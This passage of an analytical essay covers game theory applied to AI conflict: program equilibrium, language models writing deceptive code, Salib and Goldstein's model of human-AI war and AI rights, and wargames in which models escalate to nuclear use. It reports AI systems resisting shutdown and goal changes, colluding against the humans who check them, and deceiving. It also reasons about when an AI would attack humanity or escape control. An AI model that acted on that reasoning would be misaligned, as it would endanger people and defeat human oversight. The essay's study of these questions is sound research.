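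Being readable does not protect a pacifist either. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 3 when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and describe a program, PrudentBot, that avoids it by adding a condition. Before cooperating, PrudentBot must also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates, so a state following the same rule would attack one that had openly renounced force.

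### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs may be impossible to find when the opponent is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that runs the opponent's code instead of looking for a proof. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would respond to it and takes the same action.

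Suppose both A and B submit this program and ε is 5 per cent.

1. A's program has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates B's program.
2. The simulated B also has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates A's program, and so on.
3. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without looking any further. The program that ran it copies that choice, and so does each program above it, up to the real A.

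B's program works in the same way, so both cooperate. The chance that A's program needs a chain of exactly *n* simulations is ε(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. The average length is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 simulations if ε is 5 per cent and 99 if it is 1 per cent.

A player who always attacks this program gets 4 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 2ε on average. That is less than the 3 from peace if ε is below one half. The same threshold appeared in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor. Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round. Similarly, Kovarik (2024) proves that when agents watch nested simulations of their own situation before acting, their single interaction is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game.

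This equivalence matters most when an attack would disarm the victim, because the victim could not then punish the attacker in ordinary repeated dealings. With simulation, the intended victim sees the attack coming and attacks as well instead of waiting to be disarmed.

The small chance of unconditional cooperation is also a weakness. If being caught unprepared is worth −10, an ε of 5 per cent lowers the program's average payoff against a committed attacker from 2 to 1.4. A smaller ε reduces the danger but requires more computation. With a third player, each program may have to start two simulations, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the number of simulations can then grow without end. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations can go.

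Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, finds that simulation-based and proof-based programs cooperate with each other, so their designers don't need to agree on a method beforehand.

### Language models as readers and authors

Early attempts to put these ideas into practice went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Language models have since made reading an opponent's code much more practical.

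Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would presumably do better, but the task was easier than predicting how a program will treat an opponent that is reading it. A 12 per cent error rate would also be far too high if one mistake could mean ruin.

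Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model write programs to play against each other, and let it revise each program after seeing the opponent's previous version. They told some agents to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code designed to mislead its reader, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents.

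When the researchers simulated evolution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, where agents collect coins on a grid, agents with no instruction about deception took over. The programs mostly analysed their opponents' code at the start and later relied on the history of play. The results therefore partly reflect repeated dealings, which makes them weaker evidence about a single irreversible choice.

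Glass replaced code with strategies in plain English. Each strategy states when to share a sum of money with another player and when to take it all, and a language model reads both players' strategies and applies them. Of nine strategies, the one that shares with exactly those players who would share with it scored highest, and the one that always takes everything scored lowest. Two other models agreed with the first on more than 96 per cent of the decisions.

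These results depend on some favourable conditions. When two players each share only if the other would, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with their rules, and the players cooperated because the model happened to produce sharing. The payoffs also favoured cooperation, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player gains only twice as much from the other side's restraint as it loses from its own.

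Agents may be able to cooperate without seeing everything about each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about their opponents and found that more transparency led to more cooperation. They regard this as a possible danger because developers sometimes use one AI system to check another. If the systems can read each other but people cannot read them, the systems may cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve.

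### False code and hidden facts

All these results assume that the code on display is the code that will run. An inspector who has read a program must also know that it controls the missiles and that nobody will replace it before the decision. Suppose B displays a conditional cooperator, but with probability *f* the display is fake and B will attack. If A's program waits, A gets 3 when the display is genuine and 1 when it is fake. If A's program attacks, a genuine conditional cooperator attacks too, so A gets 2 either way. Waiting is better if *f* is below one half, or below about 8 per cent if A gets −10 instead of 1 when caught unprepared. These are the thresholds from the stag hunt, so unreliable displays bring back the problem of mutual fear.

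Even genuine code may not show how strong its owner is. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to programs that can reveal private information under chosen conditions. This might solve the bluffing problem, because a strong state could prove its strength without risking war. But the evidence would have to be hard to fake, and a state that proved its strength by revealing where its missiles were would make them easier to destroy.

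Readable programs also leave open which equilibrium the players reach. If both submit programs that always attack, neither gains by changing alone. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support very unequal outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Two sides that want peace may therefore still fight over whose terms to adopt.

### Racing to commit

A player who can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. If A shows B a program that A can no longer change, and that will attack unless B gives up most of the prize, B does best to give in. Each player therefore wants to commit first. Schelling compared this to haggling by post, where each party may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible terms.

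Baliga and Sjöström describe a model of such a race. Each side decides whether to try to commit itself to a larger share, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one succeeds, the other side gives in. If both succeed, they go to war, so the probability of war when both try is *q*².

Suppose two equally strong sides each hold half the prize, each would lose 0.1 by fighting, and an attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q* = 0.5. War is worth 0.4 to each, so a side that commits alone can demand 0.6. Trying to commit raises a side's expected payoff by 0.05 if the other does not try and by 0.025 if it does. If an attempt takes less than 0.025 from a side's payoff, both will try. The race to commit is then a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither side wants war. Each side expects at most 0.475 instead of the 0.5 it started with, and the risk of war is 25 per cent.

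Making war more costly can make the race to commit worse. If war costs each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, the loser of the race will accept 0.3 to avoid war, and the gain from trying to commit doubles. Baliga and Sjöström find that when each side's cost of trying to commit is known only to itself, a higher cost of war makes war more likely. Program equilibrium leaves out this race because both players submit their programs at the same time. Before either locked in its code, real agents would have to agree not to threaten each other.

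A growing power may later be able to break whatever binds it. The rising state in the earlier example could display a program that always honours the 60–40 split, but a year later it would gain by replacing that program and fighting. An outside enforcer does not help either if the rising state can outgrow it, and proposals to bind powerful AI systems through legal rights and contracts face the same difficulty. The commitment has to be in place before power shifts, and it has to hold against the rising state's later strength.

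## Would humans and AI systems have reason to attack each other?

The law today treats an AI system as its owner's property, so the system cannot make an enforceable contract or sue anyone who harms it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that this could lead to war between humans and advanced AI systems. They think the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma under present law, and that letting AI systems own property and make contracts could get both sides out of it.

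### The argument and its numbers

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider AGI systems that have goals conflicting with human goals, can reason strategically, and have moderate power.

Human and AI goals may conflict because developers train a system by rewarding the behavior they want rather than by writing in a goal, so it may learn to pursue something else. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to collect apples in a simple game while avoiding monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. In a world without monsters, it kept collecting the useless shields. A more capable system with an unwanted goal would have reason to resist shutdown, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. If it could also reason strategically, it could foresee an attempt to shut it down and prepare for it. Systems of moderate power span the wide range between those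 that people can reliably control and those that could reliably overpower humanity.

The other premise is that the law lets an owner alter or delete a system at will, and that the police and courts will back the owner. A company therefore has a strong reason to replace a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. The company keeps the benefit of the replacement, but the old system might retaliate against anyone likely to take the company's side.

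Salib and Goldstein put these incentives into a table. The humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore AI** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

A human attack can be a shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is anything that might stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each side tries to disable the other permanently, because a weaker attack would invite a counterattack. If the AI holds back, humans get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AI's payoffs mirror theirs, so attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000 if both had held back.

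Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains by taking over resources the loser would have used. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth less than 3,000, the game would be a stag hunt. They accept that a stag hunt or chicken might be the better model, but say they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest to escape.

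Their explanations do not always fit that choice. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, a short version of the argument, Salib and Goldstein (2024) write that each side attacks "for fear of the other's expected maximal aggression". That describes a stag hunt, but in their table an AI that was certain of being left alone would still attack, because attacking would raise its payoff by 2,000.

### Why a right not to be harmed would not help

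Threatening to punish an AI system that harms people would add little deterrence, because the system already expects to be deleted. A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed seems more promising, but Salib and Goldstein point out that the system's owner could still make it work almost all the time for human ends. They therefore change their model so that humans choose whether to exploit the AI, rather than whether to attack it, and the AI chooses whether to obey.

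| | AI obeys | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans exploit AI** | 3,500, 1,500 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does, and an exploited AI does better by obeying (a payoff of 1,500) than by attacking (1,000). This produces a kind of peace that depends on continued exploitation, because the AI would gain by attacking humans if they left it alone.

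The arrangement is also fragile, because the right only moves value from humans to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they would rather leave the AI alone. Together they need more than 4,000, and in the table they have 5,000 to divide. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right could satisfy both sides.

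People's promise to honour the right would be hard to believe, because they would lose by honouring it and could gain by abolishing it later. An AI that expected them to abolish it would attack first. If people expected the AI to grow stronger, they would have the same motive to attack early as a declining state.

### How trade changes the payoffs

A contract can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who agrees to pay 3. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a party that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so neither will trade. If a court makes the cheater pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2 and both sides perform.

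Humans and an AI could not use such a contract to promise not to attack each other, because if one side destroyed the other, there might be no court left and nobody to sue. But they could enforce small bargains, such as computing time for the AI in return for a new vaccine. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue for injury under tort law, because otherwise people could force it to accept their terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for human safety. They would refuse AI systems rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, which could make the systems' power harder to measure or contain.

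An attack ends all future trade. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Once both sides expect to make at least that many trades, peace becomes the best reply to peace, but attack is still the best reply to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this makes the game a stag hunt. A side should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above five in six when lasting trade is worth 10,000, or above one in three when it is worth 5,500.

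They therefore favour granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Humans would then move first in a stag hunt, and would give something up by doing so, since they could otherwise have kept everything such weak systems produce.

### Does the trade argument add up?

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But with enough discounting, no number of trades could be enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor from one trade to the next is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 is enough. With one trade a year, both sides would have to value next year's gains almost as much as this year's and be almost certain that the relationship would last. The argument therefore depends on frequent trade, which Salib and Goldstein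 expect.

In the model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total whenever it strikes, as if it lost everything it had earned from trade. The appendix gives a three-round example in which trade is worth 4 a round and a successful attack 10, so three trades (12) beat an attack. But a trader that kept its earnings would have 8 after two rounds, and in the last round it could add 4 by trading or 10 by attacking. Both sides would therefore attack in the last round and, by backward induction, in the first. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds, and their example needs that condition too.

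A more serious omission is that the model's winner takes 5,000 and then earns nothing, while traders keep earning. A real winner could use the loser's resources to earn more. If it could earn 1 a round alone, trade would need 2,500 rounds to overtake war, rather than 1,667. If it could earn 3 a round alone, trade would never overtake war. The comparison therefore depends on how much more an AI could earn by working with people than by taking what they have.

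Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This makes the mechanism plausible, but none of the trading partners in these studies could copy themselves or do without the other side's labour.

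### Why bargaining might fail

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model, in which war is wasteful and both sides would prefer some peaceful division. He argues that three obstacles to such a deal would be unusually large between humans and AI systems.

One obstacle to a deal is disagreement about who would win a war. Goldstein notes that an AI's test scores cannot be converted into its chance of victory, that nobody has ever fought such a war, and that an AI's designers often cannot explain how it reaches its decisions. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. He expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, and therefore that humans are certain to win. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, no deal can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125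 per cent. People who were certain of winning could not then reach a deal with an AI that put its own chances above 25 per cent.

Shifting power is another obstacle. Goldstein expects AI systems to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps much faster if the systems start improving themselves. Some bargains would themselves shift power, as a deal between states over high ground can. An AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and an AI that won permission to improve itself would be stronger.

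The last obstacle is a shortage of *focal points*, Schelling's term for conspicuous solutions that people can settle on without discussion. Armies have limited their wars by stopping at a shoreline or by not using gas, because each side could recognise the limit and expect the other to respect it. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they could not offer to spare human cities in return for the safety of their own. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. With his payoffs, a side should limit its attacks only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will do the same.

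This obstacle affects how destructive a war would be more than whether one would start. It might even make war less likely, because both sides gain more from a deal when they expect a war to be total.

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each obstacle. Developers could measure military abilities better, study how AI systems reach decisions, and design systems that weigh evidence much as people do. Governments could run war games, cap the growth of AI capabilities and rule out self-improvement. They could also create symmetry by separating civilian from military systems, or by giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list", which might name, for each human city, a computing centre that people would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city.

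Some of these remedies conflict. Goldstein suggests building AI systems in many different ways so that they find it hard to act together, and encouraging them to identify with existing countries. An AI state in Antarctica would instead give them a government and a base. That might make it easier for the two sides to agree to keep a war limited, but it would also make the AI side better able to fight.

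### One player with one choice

Both analyses mostly treat humanity and AI as two players, but humans don't always act together. A company might delete a faulty model for commercial reasons without consulting anyone. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law coordinates millions of people, because judges, police officers and soldiers mostly follow it. They think few judges would enforce an AI's contracts unless the law changed, even if those judges saw the advantage of doing so. But one country's law does not bind another, so an AI system that traded peacefully in one country might still expect an attack from another.

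Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of AI copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, and that the first AGI might discourage investment in others. Goldstein describes how systems with different goals might organise, starting with strikes, then pooling money for research, then setting up police forces to protect themselves, and eventually collecting taxes. He adds that they could fight a civil war without a government, as guerrillas do.

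It is unclear whether people would be safer if AI systems were divided rather than united. If a hundred systems each had an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent. A system attacking alone would be less likely to win, though, and the others might help to stop it if they were benefiting from trade. AI rights would then give most systems a reason to side with people against the few that attacked.

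The choice between attacking and ignoring is also crude. In the table, switching off one model and disabling humanity count as the same move, although the first is a routine business decision and the second would be the largest war in history. People can also restrict a system's access, copy it into storage or offer it better terms, and an AI might hide its aims or refuse to work. With more options, either side could respond proportionately and learn something about the other before risking everything.

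Economic dependence prevents war in this game only if it removes both sides' reason to attack a peaceful opponent. Suppose people depended so heavily on an AI system that attacking it while it was peaceful would be worth only 2,500 to them, less than peace. If the AI could still gain 5,000 by attacking them, they would expect it to attack, and would do better to attack too (1,000) than to wait (0).

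Humans could also choose not to build such systems. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might be wise to ban them until developers can make them safe, but they see political, practical and international obstacles to a ban.

### Trade with a much stronger partner

Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that a powerful AI might still have a use for human workers. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She should still hire the accountant, because her half-hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the work better itself.

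Trade gives an AI a reason not to attack people only if its scarcest resource is something people do not need. An AI short of specialised computer chips would save them by hiring people. An AI short of energy would gain by taking the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept this limitation. They also accept that trade would fail if AI systems no longer faced any meaningful limit on what they could do.

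Comparative advantage can show that an AI does better by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but not that trading is better than dispossessing them. Suppose human workers save an AI 10 units of computing a day, and the land and electricity they use would give it 12. The AI would then do better to take them, unless its losses from fighting outweighed the extra gain.

The argument therefore works only if war would also harm the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prepare to cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked, which might hurt AI systems much more than it hurt people. Like any second-strike capability, this deters an attack only if the AI cannot disable it first.

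### Would rights speed the shift in power?

An AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would make little difference for very weak or very powerful AI systems. People could control a weak system whether or not it had rights. If a system could overpower humanity at no risk, they write, "We are dead either way." They don't consider a system weak if it needs only money to become dangerous, because it could also get resources by persuading people or copying itself across the internet. But persuasion might fail, and a bank account would make its task much easier.

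For moderately powerful systems, they argue that rights can at worst delay a war that was going to happen anyway. They accept that the delay would be harmful if an AI used it to become unbeatable. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely war would be without rights. Suppose people have an even chance of winning a war now and no chance later. If war is certain without rights, granting them improves people's prospects as long as trade is more likely than not to last. But if the chance of war without rights is only 20 per cent, people already have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding defeat, so trade would have to be more than 90 per cent likely to last. The case for granting rights is therefore much weaker for anyone who doubts that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

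Salib and Goldstein also argue that trade avoids the problem of shifting power because it benefits both sides. Trade does help, because war would destroy the gains from it. In the earlier example, a declining state faced a rival whose chance of winning was about to rise from 30 to 70 per cent. Trade could prevent the declining state's attack by adding more than 9 per cent to the value of peace. But if the wealth from trade raised the rival's later chance of winning to 100 per cent, trade would have to add more than 32 per cent.

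They would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and could require them to disclose how they use their computing power. AI systems that owned property would have something to lose if they broke these rules. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, because many violations would do no immediate harm. The rules might work while courts could enforce them, so they would have to prevent an AI from becoming too powerful for the courts to control.

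In response to the worry that AI rights would be irreversible, Salib and Goldstein predict that people would unite to revoke them after a frightening attack. That makes the rights safer to grant but harder for AI systems to rely on. A peaceful system would know in advance that it might lose everything because of another system's actions.

### Systems that accept shutdown

An alternative remedy is to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Goldstein notes that many people in AI safety want developers to design powerful systems that people can safely turn off. For example, a company could write a code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown, and train them to follow it.

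If this succeeded, it would remove a premise of the argument, because an AI willing to be switched off would have no reason to attack out of fear. It might still attack to gain resources for its task, so the code would also have to rank human control above finishing the task. People could then switch the AI off without starting a war.

Salib and Goldstein's article gives reasons to doubt that developers can achieve this reliably. Training can produce goals that nobody intended, almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, and in experiments some models have already resisted changes to their goals. A written code does not solve that problem. Goldstein's point about off-switches adds a difficulty, because a system that already has its own aims and some power would give up its bargaining strength by accepting one. That objection is weaker if developers can train a system to accept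 shutdown before it has anything to bargain with.

Salib and Goldstein point out that even an unreliable off-switch would help. In their table, attacking peaceful humans would be worth less to an AI than peace if the switch had a better than 40 per cent chance of stopping the attack and leaving the AI with nothing. But humans would still gain by attacking a peaceful AI, and an AI that expected them to attack would still fight. Trade could change humans' incentives by making a working AI worth more to them than a deleted one.

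The two remedies are hard to combine in law. If an AI system can sue anyone who destroys it, its owner can no longer switch it off at will. A duty to accept shutdown would remove much of the security that makes the system's contracts worth having. A legislature that wanted both would have to decide who may shut a system down, on what grounds, and what happens to its property afterwards.

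## What language models do in these games

Salib and Goldstein assume that an advanced AI system would work out what game it was in and attack if it would do better by attacking. Researchers can observe a much smaller version of that choice by giving language models the rules of a game and asking for a move. Chupilkin, a researcher at the University of Oxford, did this with the game that ends as soon as anyone attacks.

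### A game that one attack ends

In every round, each player chose between "attack" and "do nothing". Chupilkin ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma but gave no numerical payoffs. Each model played against copies of itself, although the prompt did not mention this. A game lasted at most ten rounds, but in the basic version the players did not know how many rounds there would be.

Chupilkin made one change in each of three variations, adding a third player, announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting the players post messages. Four models each played the original game and every variation 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage of games in which any player attacked.

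| Model | Basic game | Three players | Ten rounds, announced | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini (Google) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, but all of its games ended in war when it was told which round was the last. GPT-5 attacked so often from the start that the variations had little room to change its behaviour. The percentages are rough because each cell had only 20 games. Sonnet's 20 basic games without an attack are compatible with a true war rate of up to about 14 per cent.

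A third player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive, because any of the three can start it. If each model's copies had attacked independently and at their two-player rates, the share of games ending in war would have risen from 65 to about 71 per cent. It actually rose to 81.3 per cent, and most of the difference came from Sonnet. Chupilkin's explanation is that restraint now requires trusting two other players at once, which fits the increase beyond 71 per cent.

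The models rarely waited to see how the other side would behave. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round. When the models were told the game would last ten rounds, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round, and only one game stayed peaceful until the tenth. Many of the students who played fixed-length games against each other put off defecting until near the end, but in those games the victim of a defection could retaliate.

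With messages, the number of first-round wars fell from 51 to 33, even though, by Chupilkin's description, players could read a message only in later rounds. This timing also casts doubt on the obvious explanation for the effect of messages, that the players reassured each other. Perhaps the prospect of talking made a long peace look more attainable, or perhaps a prompt that mentions messages elicits more cooperative answers. Games with no war in the first round nearly always stayed peaceful, with or without messages.

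### Two readings of the same rules

Chupilkin had the models explain each move. GPT-5 wrote that attacking was the cautious choice because it ruled out the worst outcome, which was being attacked while doing nothing. Sonnet wrote that an attack would trade "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes for a single best outcome".

Either argument can be right, because the prompt did not specify whether the ranking applied to each round or to the whole game. If players receive a separate payoff each round and an attack ends those payoffs, peace is valuable enough that even players who know which round is last can keep the peace until then. If the ranking covers the whole game, a known last round makes cooperation unravel back to the first. Gemini cited backward induction and gave an immediate attack as the only solution, which follows only if the ranking covers the whole game.

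So GPT-5 and Sonnet may have differed partly in how they understood the rules, rather than only in how willing they were to attack. But Sonnet did not stick to the reading that favoured peace. Only one war in the ten-round version began in the last round, so Sonnet's copies must have fought earlier in at least 19 of their 20 games, when they still had future outcomes to protect.

Chupilkin also sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. Backward induction was the main argument in 27 per cent of explanations when the models knew the number of rounds, and in about 1 per cent in the basic game. Precautionary arguments for attack rose from 28 to 34 per cent with a third player. These shares are weak evidence of what led to attacks, because a peaceful two-player game produced 20 explanations and a first-round war only two. As a result, about five-sixths of the explanations in the basic version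 came from peaceful games.

In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would remove the advantage of surprise. But in nearly half of its messages, GPT-5 openly argued for attacking.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a much richer setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total.

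On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It picked from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. When a side chose any nuclear option, even a verbal warning, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with something more violent, to represent an accident.

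At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats against cities. The table's figures for nuclear use and threats cover all of a model's games, but the win figures exclude games the model played against itself.

| Model | Used nuclear weapons | Reached threats against cities | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
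| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Nuclear threats seldom worked, as opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold", by which he meant using battlefield nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times.

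Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline, where it typically went no further than moving them forward, but in all eight games with a deadline, where it typically went as far as threatening cities. In one game it showed restraint for most of 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, one turn before the deadline. GPT-5.2 held back while there was time to recover and gambled when restraint meant certain defeat, whereas backward induction predicts that restraint would have unravelled at once.

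If deadlines had made no difference, the chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games would have been only about 3 per cent. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. One deadline scenario warned each side that the enemy was about to launch and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Another told a leader facing overthrow that "all options must be considered". A model that uses nuclear weapons after such a briefing may just be following it. The deadline probably had some effect of its own, though, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games over mining rights, where the briefing did not recommend them.

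### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring gave territory to the side that chose the more violent action, in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game outright. An all-out nuclear attack could therefore win before the victim had a chance to reply. In that respect the crisis resembled a contest without second-strike capability, where attacking first is often the best move. The rules tracked territory and military strength but not lives.

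Under the game's rules, a concession lost territory. This offers a simpler explanation for the lack of concessions than either of Payne's, which are that training makes capitulation hard to learn or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Threats against cities also had limited effect on territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so a small nuclear strike could make later threats more effective.

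The models' statements about shifting power also need careful interpretation. Payne reports that in every game between a rising and a declining state, the models wrote about acting before a window of opportunity closed, which resembles the reasoning behind preventive war. But in one explanation, Claude attributed this idea to the scenario, which described the opportunity as one that "may not come again", so it was at least partly repeating its instructions.

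The accidents complicate the count of all-out wars. Payne's main text says that only Gemini chose one deliberately and that the program escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into the other two, but some of his footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose them. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the design of the accident feature and Payne's interpretation of it. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games and could only make a side more violent, whereas real accidents can also make it weaker or slower.

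Not every game escalated. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In one game where both sides feared a first strike, Claude wrote that each might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. But when Claude played itself, the game escalated to nuclear use on the fourth turn.

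### Is the escalation in the model or in the game?

Payne traces much of the behaviour to the models themselves, including preferences they acquired in training. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about how leaders de-escalate.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation comes from how the game is designed. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they ran their own simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side, Red, was given new battlefield nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear after League and Dawson also told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

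In that test, new weapons did not lead to war, but a new objective did. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say these runs cannot settle the question. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a list. A list that includes nuclear strikes shows a model that option on every turn.

Other simulations have been less violent than Payne's. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and which most often ended in stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. First use tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, before its survival as a state was in question.

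An earlier wargame gives some support to both explanations. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight countries over 14 simulated days. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that all five models escalated in some form. The model that escalated most was the only one whose developers had not trained it further with human feedback. This fits the idea that models learn to escalate from the text they are trained on and that later training suppresses some of this tendency, though one model without the later training is thin evidence.

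Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the game's neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and the model no longer launched nuclear attacks.

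They also lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Reducing it from 1 to almost zero cut the score by 48 per cent, so part of the measured aggression came from randomness. A random choice can raise the average score far more than it can lower it, because the most peaceful actions scored −2 and a nuclear attack scored 60.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Even if their result holds for larger models, it is less reassuring than this conclusion implies. If a sentence or two can more than halve a model's aggression, a careless or hostile sentence might increase it just as easily.

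### Does more reasoning mean less cooperation?

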